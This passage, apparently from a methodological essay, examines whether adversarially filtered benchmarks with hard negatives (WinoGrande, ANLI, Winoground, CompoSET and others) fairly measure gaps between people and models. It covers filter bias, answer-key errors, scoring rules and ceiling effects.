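The argument for AFLite is that a simple classifier should not be able to solve a question that requires common sense. In one pair that it flagged, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (or, in the twin sentence, very strong). A classifier can solve this by matching the unflattering word to the unflattering description. In a pair that it kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less (or more) time to get ready for school. *Adversarial Filters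 of Dataset Biases* (2020) adds that AFLite can remove examples with misleading cues that nobody had identified in advance, whereas earlier methods targeted known cues.

However, the classifiers used RoBERTa's embeddings, and RoBERTa had already been trained on the task. A question could score highly because its wording gave the answer away or because RoBERTa had represented its meaning well. AFLite removes both kinds of question, and removing the second kind makes RoBERTa look worse at the task than it is.

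Deleting one twin and keeping the other can have a similar effect. Suppose a model always answers "trophy", so it gets one twin right and the other wrong, for a fair score of 50%. If the filter deletes the twin the model gets right, the model scores 0% on what is left. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. The 2022 paper also argues that many of the remaining sentences do not meet the criteria for a Winograd question.

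RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. On the original Winograd questions, which experts wrote, RoBERTa scored 90.1% after training on WinoGrande, and people scored 96.5%. The model therefore did 11 points worse on the filtered test, and people did 2.5 points worse. The model's larger drop fits the asymmetry but isn't clear evidence of it, because the tests also differ in authorship and quality, and the filter used RoBERTa's embeddings.

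Later models' scores came closer to people's. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2%, but says there had been little progress in common-sense reasoning. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5% and Google's Gemma 2 27B at 83.7%.

### Writing questions until the model fails

Test-makers can also have people write the hard items. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for ANLI, a test of natural language inference. The task is to judge from a passage whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

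A writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement to fit the label. If the model got the label wrong, the writer stopped. Otherwise the writer saw the model's probabilities for each label and tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then checked each statement the model had mislabeled, and a third settled disagreements. The test contains only items that the model mislabeled and that passed this check, so people agree with the answer key partly because items that failed the check were left out.

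Nie and colleagues collected three rounds of items and trained a stronger model after each. BERT was the opponent in the first round and versions of RoBERTa in the other two, so we can compare how each model does on items selected against it and on items selected against the other. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa when both trained on the same two ordinary inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Chance is 33%.

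| Model | Ordinary test (SNLI) | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0% | 28.9% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% |

RoBERTa scored slightly higher than BERT on the ordinary test. It led by 48 points on statements written to fool BERT, and trailed by 3.5 points on statements written to fool RoBERTa. The RoBERTa models that the writers faced in round 2 had trained on additional data, and one with that training scored only 19.3%. So which of two test-takers scores higher can depend on which one the items were chosen to fool. The same problem can affect a comparison between people and a model, but no round of ANLI selected statements because they fooled people.

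The table also contains evidence that different models find the same items hard. RoBERTa was not used to choose the round 1 items, yet it scored 45 points lower on them than on SNLI and kept only 24% of its above-chance accuracy. The passages explain some of this loss, since SNLI uses short image captions and ANLI uses texts of several sentences, but they probably don't explain all of it.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hand-labelled ANLI's development items by the kinds of inference they require, to find out which kinds gave models the most trouble. A low score on one kind of inference points to a particular weakness, whereas a low score on "statements that fooled BERT" could have many causes.

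### Keeping what models miss and people get right

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies both conditions to questions about photographs, though it selected against models indirectly. It searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs in which models such as CLIP and BLIP-2 matched a photograph to the wrong caption or a caption to the wrong photograph. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions with different answers for the two photographs. Two annotators answered each question, and *NaturalBench* kept it only if both agreed on the right answer.

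A separate group of three people took the finished test and answered 97.5% of questions correctly, which suggests that the annotators' agreement was not luck. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 81.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.2% and OpenAI's o3 86.1%. When four linked questions counted only if all four answers were right, people scored 92.1% and o3 scored 55.1%. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

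Almost none of the 55 models tested were used to choose the photographs, so errors peculiar to CLIP or BLIP-2 cannot explain all of the gap. But many of the open models process images with a component from the CLIP family, so they may get a pair wrong for the same reason CLIP does.

Models also scored lower because they tended to give the same answer, often "yes", for both photographs. When the makers adjusted GPT-4o's decision threshold so that it had to answer differently for each, the share of questions it got right for both photographs rose from 65% to 94%. The adjustment requires knowing which photographs belong together, and it raises the chance level from 25% to 50%. Even after correcting for chance, the score rose from 53% to 88%. GPT-4o could usually tell which photograph fitted "yes" better, even when it answered "yes" to both.

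### What happens when many models take turns as the filter

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) directly tested how much the choice of filter matters. They used 18 language models and four datasets: MNLI and SNLI, which test inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They adapted AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training questions and then decided which test questions to remove. They used each model in turn as the filter and gave each resulting test to separately trained copies of all 18. They averaged the results over several random runs.

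Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI questions. When the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, was the filter, no model scored above 45% (chance was about 33%). Even the best model kept at most about a fifth of its above-chance accuracy. Filtering had less effect on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed far above chance.

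The ranking of the models changed depending on the filter. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that close scores explain this on MNLI and SNLI, because once all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions are enough to change their order. But close scores do not explain why models did especially badly on tests that they had filtered themselves. No model rose in the ranking on its own test, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

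The team found signs of the same bias in ANLI. Most models scored near chance on the second and third rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, the opponent in those rounds, scored clearly below chance. These results are less certain because few tests of this kind exist and only two of the 18 models had been opponents in any of them.

Defenders of filtered tests can reply that such items hurt other models too, which would not happen if the filter had only collected one model's accidental errors. HellaSwag strongly supports this reply. BERT-Large was the filter and still scored higher than every other model tested, while an older system fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag. Some of the difficulty must therefore be common to these models.

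The models could still share that difficulty for a narrower reason than a lack of understanding. Most of the 18 models in Phang and colleagues' study had similar designs, so they may share quirks that a different kind of model would not have. Errors in the answer keys would also lower every model's score.

### Why hard sets collect disputed answers

A test-maker who keeps only the questions a model appears to get wrong also keeps questions where the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that a model gets 90% of the other 980 right, missing 98. If it answers the 20 faulty questions correctly, those answers are all marked wrong too. The test-maker then keeps 118 questions, of which 17% are faulty, compared with 2% at the start.

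ANLI's construction suggests that this problem arises in practice. Across all three rounds, the model's answer differed from the writer's label on 18.5% of statements, but human checkers confirmed the model's error on only 9.5%, so about half of the apparent errors were unconfirmed. Nie and colleagues left the unconfirmed ones out of the test, but some of the confirmed ones are open to dispute. One passage defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The statement to be judged is that they are good for both kinds of combat, and its official label is "definitely incorrect". One of the three checkers judged it neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect, which is defensible because some melee weapons can be thrown.

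Phang and colleagues measured disagreement more systematically. Five people had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and a question counted as valid if at least three of them agreed. As the filter got stronger, the labellers had disagreed on a larger share of the remaining questions. Agreement was very high on the questions the filter removed in its first pass.

This finding matters for people's scores as well as models'. The rate at which individual annotators agree with the majority is a rough measure of human accuracy, though it tends to be too high because each annotator's label helps decide the majority. That rate fell on the filtered sets. If researchers compared models with single people on those sets, premise 1 might not hold. Comparing models with the majority vote would hide this problem, because the majority is right by definition.

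People may disagree about a question because it is difficult, not only because it is ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues could not tell which of these explained the disputed questions. They suggest collecting more labels for such questions and asking models to predict how people's answers divide. With that scoring, a model that split its probability between two labels on a disputed question could earn credit for doing so.

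### Whether tempting options do the damage

If hard negatives make a test hard, they should be chosen more often than other wrong options. This can be checked on two benchmarks from 2026 whose items were not selected by looking for a model's errors.

For *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) generated eight kinds of visual puzzle by computer, with wrong options designed to catch particular mistakes. One kind involves mentally rotating a shape, and another involves working out where the holes will be when a punched sheet of paper is unfolded. Puzzles of both these kinds have four options, including one planted distractor that closely resembles the right answer. If errors were random, a third of them would fall on the distractor.

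Models' errors were consistent with an even spread for rotation (*p* = 0.44) and for paper folding (*p* = 0.52). People's errors leaned towards the distractor in paper folding (*p* = 0.014) and perhaps in rotation (*p* = 0.073). On this evidence, the hard negatives tempted people more than models. However, the human result rests on only about 30 errors for each kind of puzzle, because thirty participants answered five questions of each kind and got about 80% right.

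The models spread their wrong answers evenly because most of them scored close to the chance level of 25% on these two puzzles, and a test-taker who is guessing will not favour any wrong option. Near-chance scores also explain why models lost less accuracy than people as the puzzles got harder, an apparent reversal of the asymmetry. People's accuracy fell from above 80% on easy puzzles to 25% on the hardest, while models had little accuracy to lose and stayed between 20% and 45% throughout. The asymmetry can appear only on tasks that models can do when the items are easy. The models were also not the newest. The commercial ones were GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

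*SAGE* (Kwon, DG and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that models can do. A test-taker reads a phrase and picks the picture that shows what one word in it means. For the verb "serve", the right picture might show someone serving food, and a hard negative might show someone serving a ball. For names, the hard negatives show other things the name could refer to. "Shadow", for example, could be a drone, a film or a fictional character. The team chose these negatives by meaning, using dictionary senses and lists of candidate entities, and added random pictures when there were too few.

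They then had the model Gemma3-12B compare each wrong picture with the right one. It ranked a hard negative above the right picture 26.4% of the time for verbs and 14.6% for names. For random wrong pictures, the rates were 11.6% and 3.0%. When hard negatives replaced random ones, the model kept about 61% of its above-chance accuracy on verbs and 75% on names. This supports premise 2, that models lose much accuracy on hard items, without the risk that the makers had chosen the items because Gemma got them wrong.

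Three annotators independently chose pictures for a sample of 200 questions from each set in the benchmark. Their majority choice matched the key on about 88% of the verb questions and 93% of the name questions, counting three-way disagreements as misses. The best model tested, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 74.3% and 73.6% on the full sets. That is a gap of 14 to 19 points on items that nobody selected for fooling a model, although a majority vote overstates how well one person would do. Kwon and colleagues did not report people's accuracy separately for random and hard negatives, so it is unknown whether hard negatives lowered people's accuracy less than the models'.

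## How scoring changes the gap: matching images to captions

Even when the items are fair and the answer key is correct, the size of the gap between people and models depends on the scoring rule. Accuracy is a poor measure of lost ability when scores are near 100%, because a test-taker who easily tells right answers from wrong ones may lose much of that ability and still make few mistakes. This ceiling effect can make hard wrong answers seem to hurt models more than people, even when both lose the same amount of ability.

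### Why a high score can hide a loss

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study decisions based on uncertain impressions. It measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"). Suppose a test-taker forms an impression of how well each option fits and picks the one that seems to fit better. The strength of these impressions follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for wrong options and *d′* for right ones.

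With two options, the difference between the impressions averages *d′* and has a standard deviation of √2. The test-taker is right whenever that difference is above zero, so

accuracy = Φ(*d′* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

If hard negatives halved everyone's *d′*, a person whose *d′* fell from 6 to 3 would go from 100% to 98% accuracy, while a model whose *d′* fell from 3 to 1.5 would go from 98% to 86%. Both would lose the same proportion of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the model would appear to lose far more. Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem, because the person would keep nearly all of their above-chance accuracy and the model only about three-quarters.

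In West and colleagues' image test, people and CLIP models both scored 100% or close to it on the easy items. Scores that high put no upper limit on *d′*. Even a perfect score on 500 two-option items shows only that *d′* is probably above about 3.5, so we can't tell whether people or models had the higher *d′* on the easy items. This ceiling effect undermines the claim that the hard items hurt models more, but not the finding that people scored higher on them. Testers could avoid the problem by using easy items that both people and models sometimes get wrong.

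### Winoground and the group score

The choice of scoring rule has mattered most for tests that ask models to match images to captions. The best known is *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), for which four experts assembled 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption is a hard negative for the other's image, and a system that detected only which objects were present could not tell the captions apart.

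The system gives each combination of image and caption a number for how well they fit. Let *s*₁₂ be the number for image 1 with caption 2, and so on, so that *s*₁₁ and *s*₂₂ belong to the correct pairs. Winoground has three scores:

- The text score credits an item if each image fits its own caption better than the other caption: *s*₁₁ > *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₂ > *s*₂₁.
- The image score credits an item if each caption fits its own image better than the other image: *s*₁₁ > *s*₂₁ and *s*₂₂ > *s*₁₂.
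- The group score credits an item only if all four comparisons are right.

A system that produced random numbers would get text and image scores of 25% each. For the group score, both correct pairs must outrank both incorrect ones. Four numbers can be ranked in 24 ways. The correct pairs take the top two places in 4 of these, because they can come in either order and so can the incorrect pairs. The chance level for the group score is therefore 4/24, or about 17%.

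People had a text score of 89.5%, an image score of 88.5% and a group score of 85.5%. None of the models tested in 2022 beat the chance level of 16.7% on the group score. The best, VinVL, got 14.5%, and CLIP got 8%. The items that were hard for people also differed from those that were hard for models. People scored higher on captions with two main statements, which tend to be longer, than on captions with one (93.5% against 82.5%), while VinVL scored lower (6.5% against 17.5%).

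Winoground has no easy version, so these scores show a gap between people and models but not that hard wrong answers widen it. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough easy condition for models by having CLIP rank all 800 captions for each image. The right caption was in the top ten for 78% of images, so CLIP could usually reject most of the unrelated captions. The right caption was in the top two for 48% of images and ranked first for only 27%.

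Diwan and colleagues judged that only 171 of Winoground's 400 items directly test whether a system understands how words combine. Some of the others require reading the French words for hot and cold in a picture, or knowing that lizards are cold-blooded. On 38 items, a crucial detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's group score on those was zero. The models still did badly on the 171 direct items, so the others only partly explain the low scores.

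### Scoring both pairs together

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates what models can do. They propose a matching score, which credits an item if the correct pairing has the higher total:

*s*₁₁ + *s*₂₂ > *s*₁₂ + *s*₂₁

There are only two ways to pair two images with two captions, so the chance level is 1/2. An item can pass this test and fail the group score, as with these invented numbers:

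| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Image 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The correct pairing totals 0.60 and the incorrect one 0.54, so the item passes under the matching score. Each image also fits its own caption better than the other caption. But caption 2 has a higher number with image 1 (0.30) than with its own image (0.26), so the item fails under the image score and the group score. This happens because image 1 gets higher numbers than image 2 with both captions. The matching score cancels any such advantage because each total includes each image and caption once.

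The matching score can also be too generous. If captions 1 and 2 scored 0.34 and 0.28 with image 1, and 0.27 and 0.26 with image 2, the correct pairing would still win by 0.60 to 0.55. Yet the system would choose the wrong caption for image 2 if it saw that image alone. It gets the item right only because the correct caption leads by 0.06 on image 1 and trails by just 0.01 on image 2.

The ceiling effect applies to these scores too, but to different degrees. The table shows the expected scores of a test-taker whose four impressions vary independently, as in the *d′* calculation above:

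| *d′* | Two options | Group score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 63% | 93% |
| 0 | 50% | 17% | 50% |

When *d′* falls from 3 to 1.5, the group score drops by 31 points and the matching score by about 7. Researchers could therefore report a large or small loss from the same answers, depending on which score they used.

### Whether GPT-4.1 passed people

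Zhu and colleagues used both rules to score GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is now several generations old, on Winoground. Its result rose from 69.75% under the group score to 91.38% under the matching score. They describe this as the first result to surpass estimated human performance, which they put at 85.5%. The result for SigLIP-B16, a smaller model that works much like CLIP, rose from 10.25% to 67%.

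But the 85.5% is a group score. To compare it with a matching score, we can calculate how far each lies between chance and a perfect score. GPT-4.1's matching score gives (91.38 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.83, and people's group score gives (85.5 − 16.67) / (100 − 16.67) = 0.83, so they are level. When group scores are used for both, people are ahead, 0.83 to 0.64.

Human scores would probably rise under the matching score as well. Thrush and colleagues showed crowd workers one image and one caption at a time and asked whether they matched. At least ten workers judged each combination, and its rating was the share who answered yes. For one item, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images, although the experts preferred one image. Because of that tie, the item failed under the group score. But the workers preferred the right image for the other caption,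 so the correct pairing had the higher total rating and the item would have passed under the matching score.

Under the table's assumptions, a test-taker with a group score of 85.5% would have a matching score of about 99%. The true human score could be lower, since some human mistakes came from ambiguous items rather than random variation. Researchers could calculate the actual figure from the workers' original answers.

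People also scored lower because they judged each combination of image and caption separately. Diwan and colleagues point out that some captions describe both images acceptably, or neither quite accurately, so the right answer is clear only when both images and both captions are visible. Even a perfect respondent could fail such an item in this format. Thrush and colleagues themselves expected people to score substantially higher if they saw everything together.

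The matching score, by contrast, assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, so a system that is confident about one pair gets the other by elimination. SigLIP-B16's accuracy was 67% when it matched two images with two captions, but 44% when Zhu and colleagues removed the grouping and had it match all 800 images with all 800 captions. The larger task is much harder, and random guessing would get almost nothing right, but the comparison shows how much the grouping helps.

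Zhu and colleagues defend the matching score by noting that a model can turn a correct matching into a pass under the group score. The model picks the pairing with the higher total, then trains on it until all four comparisons are consistent with it. This works, but they calculate that it would also raise a random guesser's group score from 1/6 to 1/2. A score obtained this way is therefore not comparable with the score of people who judged each combination separately.

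GPT-4.1 thus has not clearly passed people, but the scoring rule caused much of the apparent gap on Winoground. This was especially true for SigLIP-B16, which was below chance on the group score but about a third of the way from chance to perfect on the matching score.

### Why a single similarity score loses who has which property

CLIP and SigLIP are dual encoders. One network computes an embedding of the image, and a separate network computes an embedding of the caption. Both embeddings have the same number of entries. The system scales them to a standard length, multiplies their corresponding entries and adds the products to get a similarity score. This design suits search because a company can compute the embeddings of a million images once, then compare each new query with all of them using little computation. But the image network doesn't receive the caption, so CLIP can't re-examine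 the image for a detail the caption mentions.

Suppose a caption's embedding were the sum of its words' embeddings. Then "a red tin next to a blue bottle" and "a blue tin next to a red bottle" would have the same embedding, because the order of addition makes no difference. Every image would fit both captions equally well. The embedding would record that red, blue, a tin and a bottle were present, but not which object was red.

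Real encoders are more complex than that, and an embedding could in principle have a separate component for "red tin". But CLIP learned by picking an image's caption out of a large batch of mostly unrelated ones, and recognising the objects and colours is usually enough to do that.

Evidence suggests that the information gets lost mainly when the model compares the image with the caption. Diwan and colleagues made several rewordings of each Winoground caption and found that the embeddings of one caption's rewordings were easy to separate from those of its twin's rewordings. The text encoders evidently registered the difference in word order, but giving the models these rewordings did not help them match captions to images.

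*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) gives further evidence from LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives CLIP's image features patch by patch and can process them together with the caption. On Winoground, its text score was 46.75% and its group score was 30%, compared with a text score of 28.25% and a group score of 7.25% for the CLIP model that supplied the features. Both models were tested on the same images and used the same network to process them first, so CLIP's single similarity score had left out information that the features contained.

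### What a different comparison recovers

In the worked example above, image 1 had higher numbers with both captions. Anudeep and Poddar find that this is common in dual encoders. What the two captions share, such as a lightbulb and some plants, contributes to the similarity score, and one image may resemble that shared content more than the other does. They remove this advantage without retraining the model:

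1. They average the embeddings of the two captions, which gives a direction representing what the captions have in common.
2. They subtract from each image embedding the part that lies along that direction.
3. They rescale the image embeddings to the standard length and compare them with the captions again.

In the worked example, the average of each image's two numbers is the part due to shared content, which is 0.32 for image 1 and 0.25 for image 2. Subtracting it leaves 0.02 and −0.02 for image 1, and −0.01 and 0.01 for image 2. All four comparisons are now right, and rescaling the results doesn't change that.

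Across five CLIP and SigLIP models, the correction raised Winoground group scores by 21 to 27 percentage points. OpenAI's smaller CLIP model went from 9% to 31%. Before the correction, about 60% of the items that this model failed under the image score had the higher total for the correct pairing, and failed only because one image scored higher with both captions. The correction depends on knowing both captions. When Anudeep and Poddar removed the average of two unrelated captions instead, the group score fell to 7%.

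The method never changes which caption scores higher for an image. Anudeep and Poddar prove that the new group score always equals the old text score, so if the wrong caption scored higher for an image before, it still does. For OpenAI's smaller CLIP, the wrong caption scored higher for at least one image in 69% of the items.

The gain is also less impressive once chance is taken into account. Because the new group score equals the text score, a random guesser would now get 25% rather than 16.7%. CLIP's 31% is only 8% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and the best model's 37.25% is 16% of the way. The new scoring explains why dual encoders scored below chance on Winoground, but they are still not far above chance under it.

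### Changing one detail of a scene

The two images in a Winoground pair are usually different photographs, so a system may tell them apart by features unrelated to the wording. Delisle and Perona (2026) built a more controlled test in *CompoSET*. They generated 80 realistic scenes and had an image model change one detail at a time, such as the colour of a tin or the number of cups. This gave 1,776 pairs of images, each with matching captions. On average, the two images in a pair differ in 8% of their pixels, compared with about 97% in Winoground.

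All 22 dual encoders tested had group scores below the 16.7% chance level. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, scored 13.9%. The same model scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an older test with the same chance level but less closely matched images.

An advantage for one image cannot explain this result. If researchers removed the shared content as Anudeep and Poddar did, each model's group score would equal its text score. The best group score on CompoSET would then be 24.5%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. Removing the average of the two images from the captions would not help much either, because the group score would then equal the image score, which was at most 29.6%. A matching score, which cancels any advantage for one image or one caption, might still reveal some ability, but by the ordinary measures even the best dual encoders barely detect a single changed detail.

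Group scores ranged from 17% to 52% when one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less when two objects swapped colours. The exception was DreamLIP, which had trained on long, detailed descriptions of images and scored 18.6%. The low scores on swaps are what we would expect if the embeddings record which colours are present but not where.

The very low scores on exchanged colours don't establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong arrangement. If a model is barely sensitive to the exchange but scores one image or caption higher regardless of what it is paired with, it will fail nearly every item under the group score without preferring the wrong arrangement. GPT-4o lost points on *NaturalBench* in a similar way because it tended to answer "yes" to both photographs.

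Delisle and Perona also tested three models that examine each image and caption together, on 200 of the pairs. The models had to choose between two captions for an image, or between two images for a caption:

| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

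Sonnet 4.6 did about three times as well as the best dual encoder, but Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear to have done no better. The group scores are not directly comparable, because these three models made four separate choices instead of producing four numbers to rank. If each choice were a coin toss, all four would be right 1 time in 16, or 6.25%, so 12% and 13% are not below chance.

The lower scores are partly due to the order of the options. Gemini chose the correct image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second. Delisle and Perona asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, which keeps the order from favouring the right answer but does not remove Gemini's tendency to choose the first image. Gemini's text score shows that it could often tell which caption was right, but its group score of 12% does not reflect this.

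None of the three models was among the strongest by late 2026. CompoSET also has no human baseline. One of its makers checked every pair and discarded 22% of the candidates. This suggests that a careful person can see the remaining changes, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary test-taker would notice them. The results are good evidence that dual encoders have a real weakness, but weaker evidence about how models in general compare with people.

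### Hard negatives that need no image

A faulty test can also make models look better than they are. SugarCrepe, a 2023 test, shows an image with a right caption and a wrong one. It was designed to remove clues that had let models reject the wrong captions in earlier tests without looking at the image, but some clues remained. In two categories, the wrong caption adds an object or a property that the image lacks, which usually makes it longer. Anudeep and Poddar found that always choosing the shorter caption was right about 99% of the time in both categories.

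The length rule was almost useless on captions that swap two objects or properties. A small network that Anudeep and Poddar trained to recognise correct pairs from CLIP's embeddings was almost useless on them too, choosing correctly 50% to 51.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A high overall score on SugarCrepe can therefore combine very different results on different kinds of hard negative.

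Replacing the image with a blank one directly tests whether a question requires vision. Chodavarapu (2026) did this in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* with multiple-choice questions generated from the labels of existing photographs. Each question had one right answer and two hard negatives, so random guessing would score 33.3% on average. On 500 questions about how things in the picture relate to each other, six openly available models scored between 66% and 95% when given only a uniform grey image.

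One such question asks which statement correctly describes the relationship between a man and his pants. A wrong option might be that the pants are wearing the man. This is a hard negative by the definition used here, but anyone can reject it without seeing the photograph.

With one wording of the prompt, all six models were more accurate with the grey image than with the real one. LLaVA-1.5, for example, scored 90.2% with the grey image and 83.2% with the real one. But on questions about colour, the real image added 18 to 39 points for the three models that Chodavarapu studied most closely.

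Such clues make the asymmetry harder to find, because a model can keep a high score on hard negatives without using the image. They also complicate premise 3, that the test is fair to both people and models. If models use a clue in the wording while people examine the photograph, similar scores would not mean that both had relied on the image.

### What training on hard negatives teaches

Training on hard negatives raises scores, as we would expect if models lose accuracy because they have had little practice with near misses. But the gains don't always come from the ability the test is supposed to measure.

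In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested models on single facts and on full captions containing the same facts. For example, a model had to prefer "There is a sofa in the image" to the same sentence with "chair", and then make the same choice when the word appeared in a longer description. The wrong options were therefore equally close to the truth in both tests, and only the amount of surrounding text changed.

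CLIP was right about 69.5% of the time on single facts and lost 2.3% of that accuracy on full captions. CE-CLIP, a version trained on hard negatives, scored 87% on SugarCrepe, compared with CLIP's 81%. It was also right more often on single facts, at 72.6%, but lost 3.7% of that accuracy on full captions. FSC-CLIP, also trained on hard negatives, lost less than CLIP. Training on hard negatives can therefore help a model recognise objects and properties, but it can make the model either better or worse at keeping track of them in a longer caption.

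On a sample of the questions, people scored about 94% with both the full captions and the single facts. Nearly all of CLIP's deficit was already present on the single facts. Gandhi and colleagues' result suggests that models sometimes fail on complex captions because they don't recognise one thing in the picture, rather than because they can't combine several.

Training on hard negative captions may have helped NegCLIP a little on CompoSET. It scored 7.0%, still far below chance, while the model it started from, OpenAI's smaller CLIP, scored 4.4%. Delisle and Perona argue that such training does not carry over to CompoSET, because another version of CLIP scored 7.8% without it. But that version had learned from a different and larger collection of images.

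Chodavarapu found larger gains in models that process images and text together. After fine-tuning on questions with hard negatives, LLaVA-NeXT improved from 62.8% to 85.9% on the spatial-relation questions in CV-Bench, an independent test. LLaVA-1.5 gained only 3.2 points and Idefics2 gained 6. Control versions trained on other kinds of question improved much less or not at all, so most of the benefit came from training on spatial questions.

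LLaVA-NeXT kept about two-thirds of its gain on relation words that had appeared in training only as wrong options, so it had not just memorised which words tended to be right. But it gained at most about 3 points when judging whether statements about spatial relations were true or false, and the other two models did not improve on this task. Fine-tuning on other kinds of question made LLaVA-1.5 answer "true" too often, which lowered its accuracy by 3 points.

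## Whether people and models took the same test

Even when the questions are sound and the scoring rule is the same, people and models often take a test under different conditions. People may get instructions, practice questions and time to reread, while a model gets one prompt. Researchers may also discard careless workers' answers and let several people vote on each question. Any of these differences could make people look steadier than models as the wrong options become more tempting. Premise 3, that the test is fair to both, would then be false.

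### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people also lose track of a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another because they run out of memory, not because they don't know the grammar.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence when they compare people with machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but poor control of their hands could also explain this. In experiments that required no hand control, infants stared longer at an object that floated without support, which suggests they had expected it to fall.

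A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the rules for combining them, which suggests that the vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machines' limits, or fitting the task to each. In one experiment, people and neural networks tried to recognise an object from smaller and smaller patches of a photograph. People's accuracy stayed almost perfect and then dropped suddenly, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly too. Hard negatives raise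 the same problem, because the wrong options that best mislead models may not be the ones that best mislead people.

### Excusing failures

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply the distinction to models in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds merely memorised the answers, but they tend to conclude that a model that fails lacks the ability. If a person had failed, they would consider nerves or a confusing question. Millière and Rathkopf call this a form of anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging models by human standards without good reason.

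They describe three obstacles that can hide a model's competence. The task may demand some extra skill, another process inside the model may interfere, or the model may have too little computation available. They illustrate the lack of computation with a question from WinoGrande, the common-sense test. Someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model must choose whether that was the "glow sticks" or the "jars". Researchers can set how many times this model repeats its internal computation. It favoured "jars" when given few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more. The question and the options stayed the same, so the first answer did not show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

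The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) warn in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* that if defenders of models can reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could ever disprove the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

On Millière and Rathkopf's account, an obstacle excuses a failure only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability in question. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the obstacle and seeing whether accuracy recovers.

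To explain the asymmetry, an obstacle must also do more harm on hard items than on easy ones, and removing it must not give the answer away. If a new prompt helps a model choose the right summary even when researchers hide the article, the prompt has made the answer easier to guess.

Models still fail at some tasks when the test is fair. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The images were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was not clearly above chance after a million.

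Even this result may not apply to all networks of that kind. These networks passed information in one direction only, and the experimenters thought that design had a fundamental limit. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, based on their own tests of visual reasoning, that feedback might not be necessary.

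### Instructions, practice and screening

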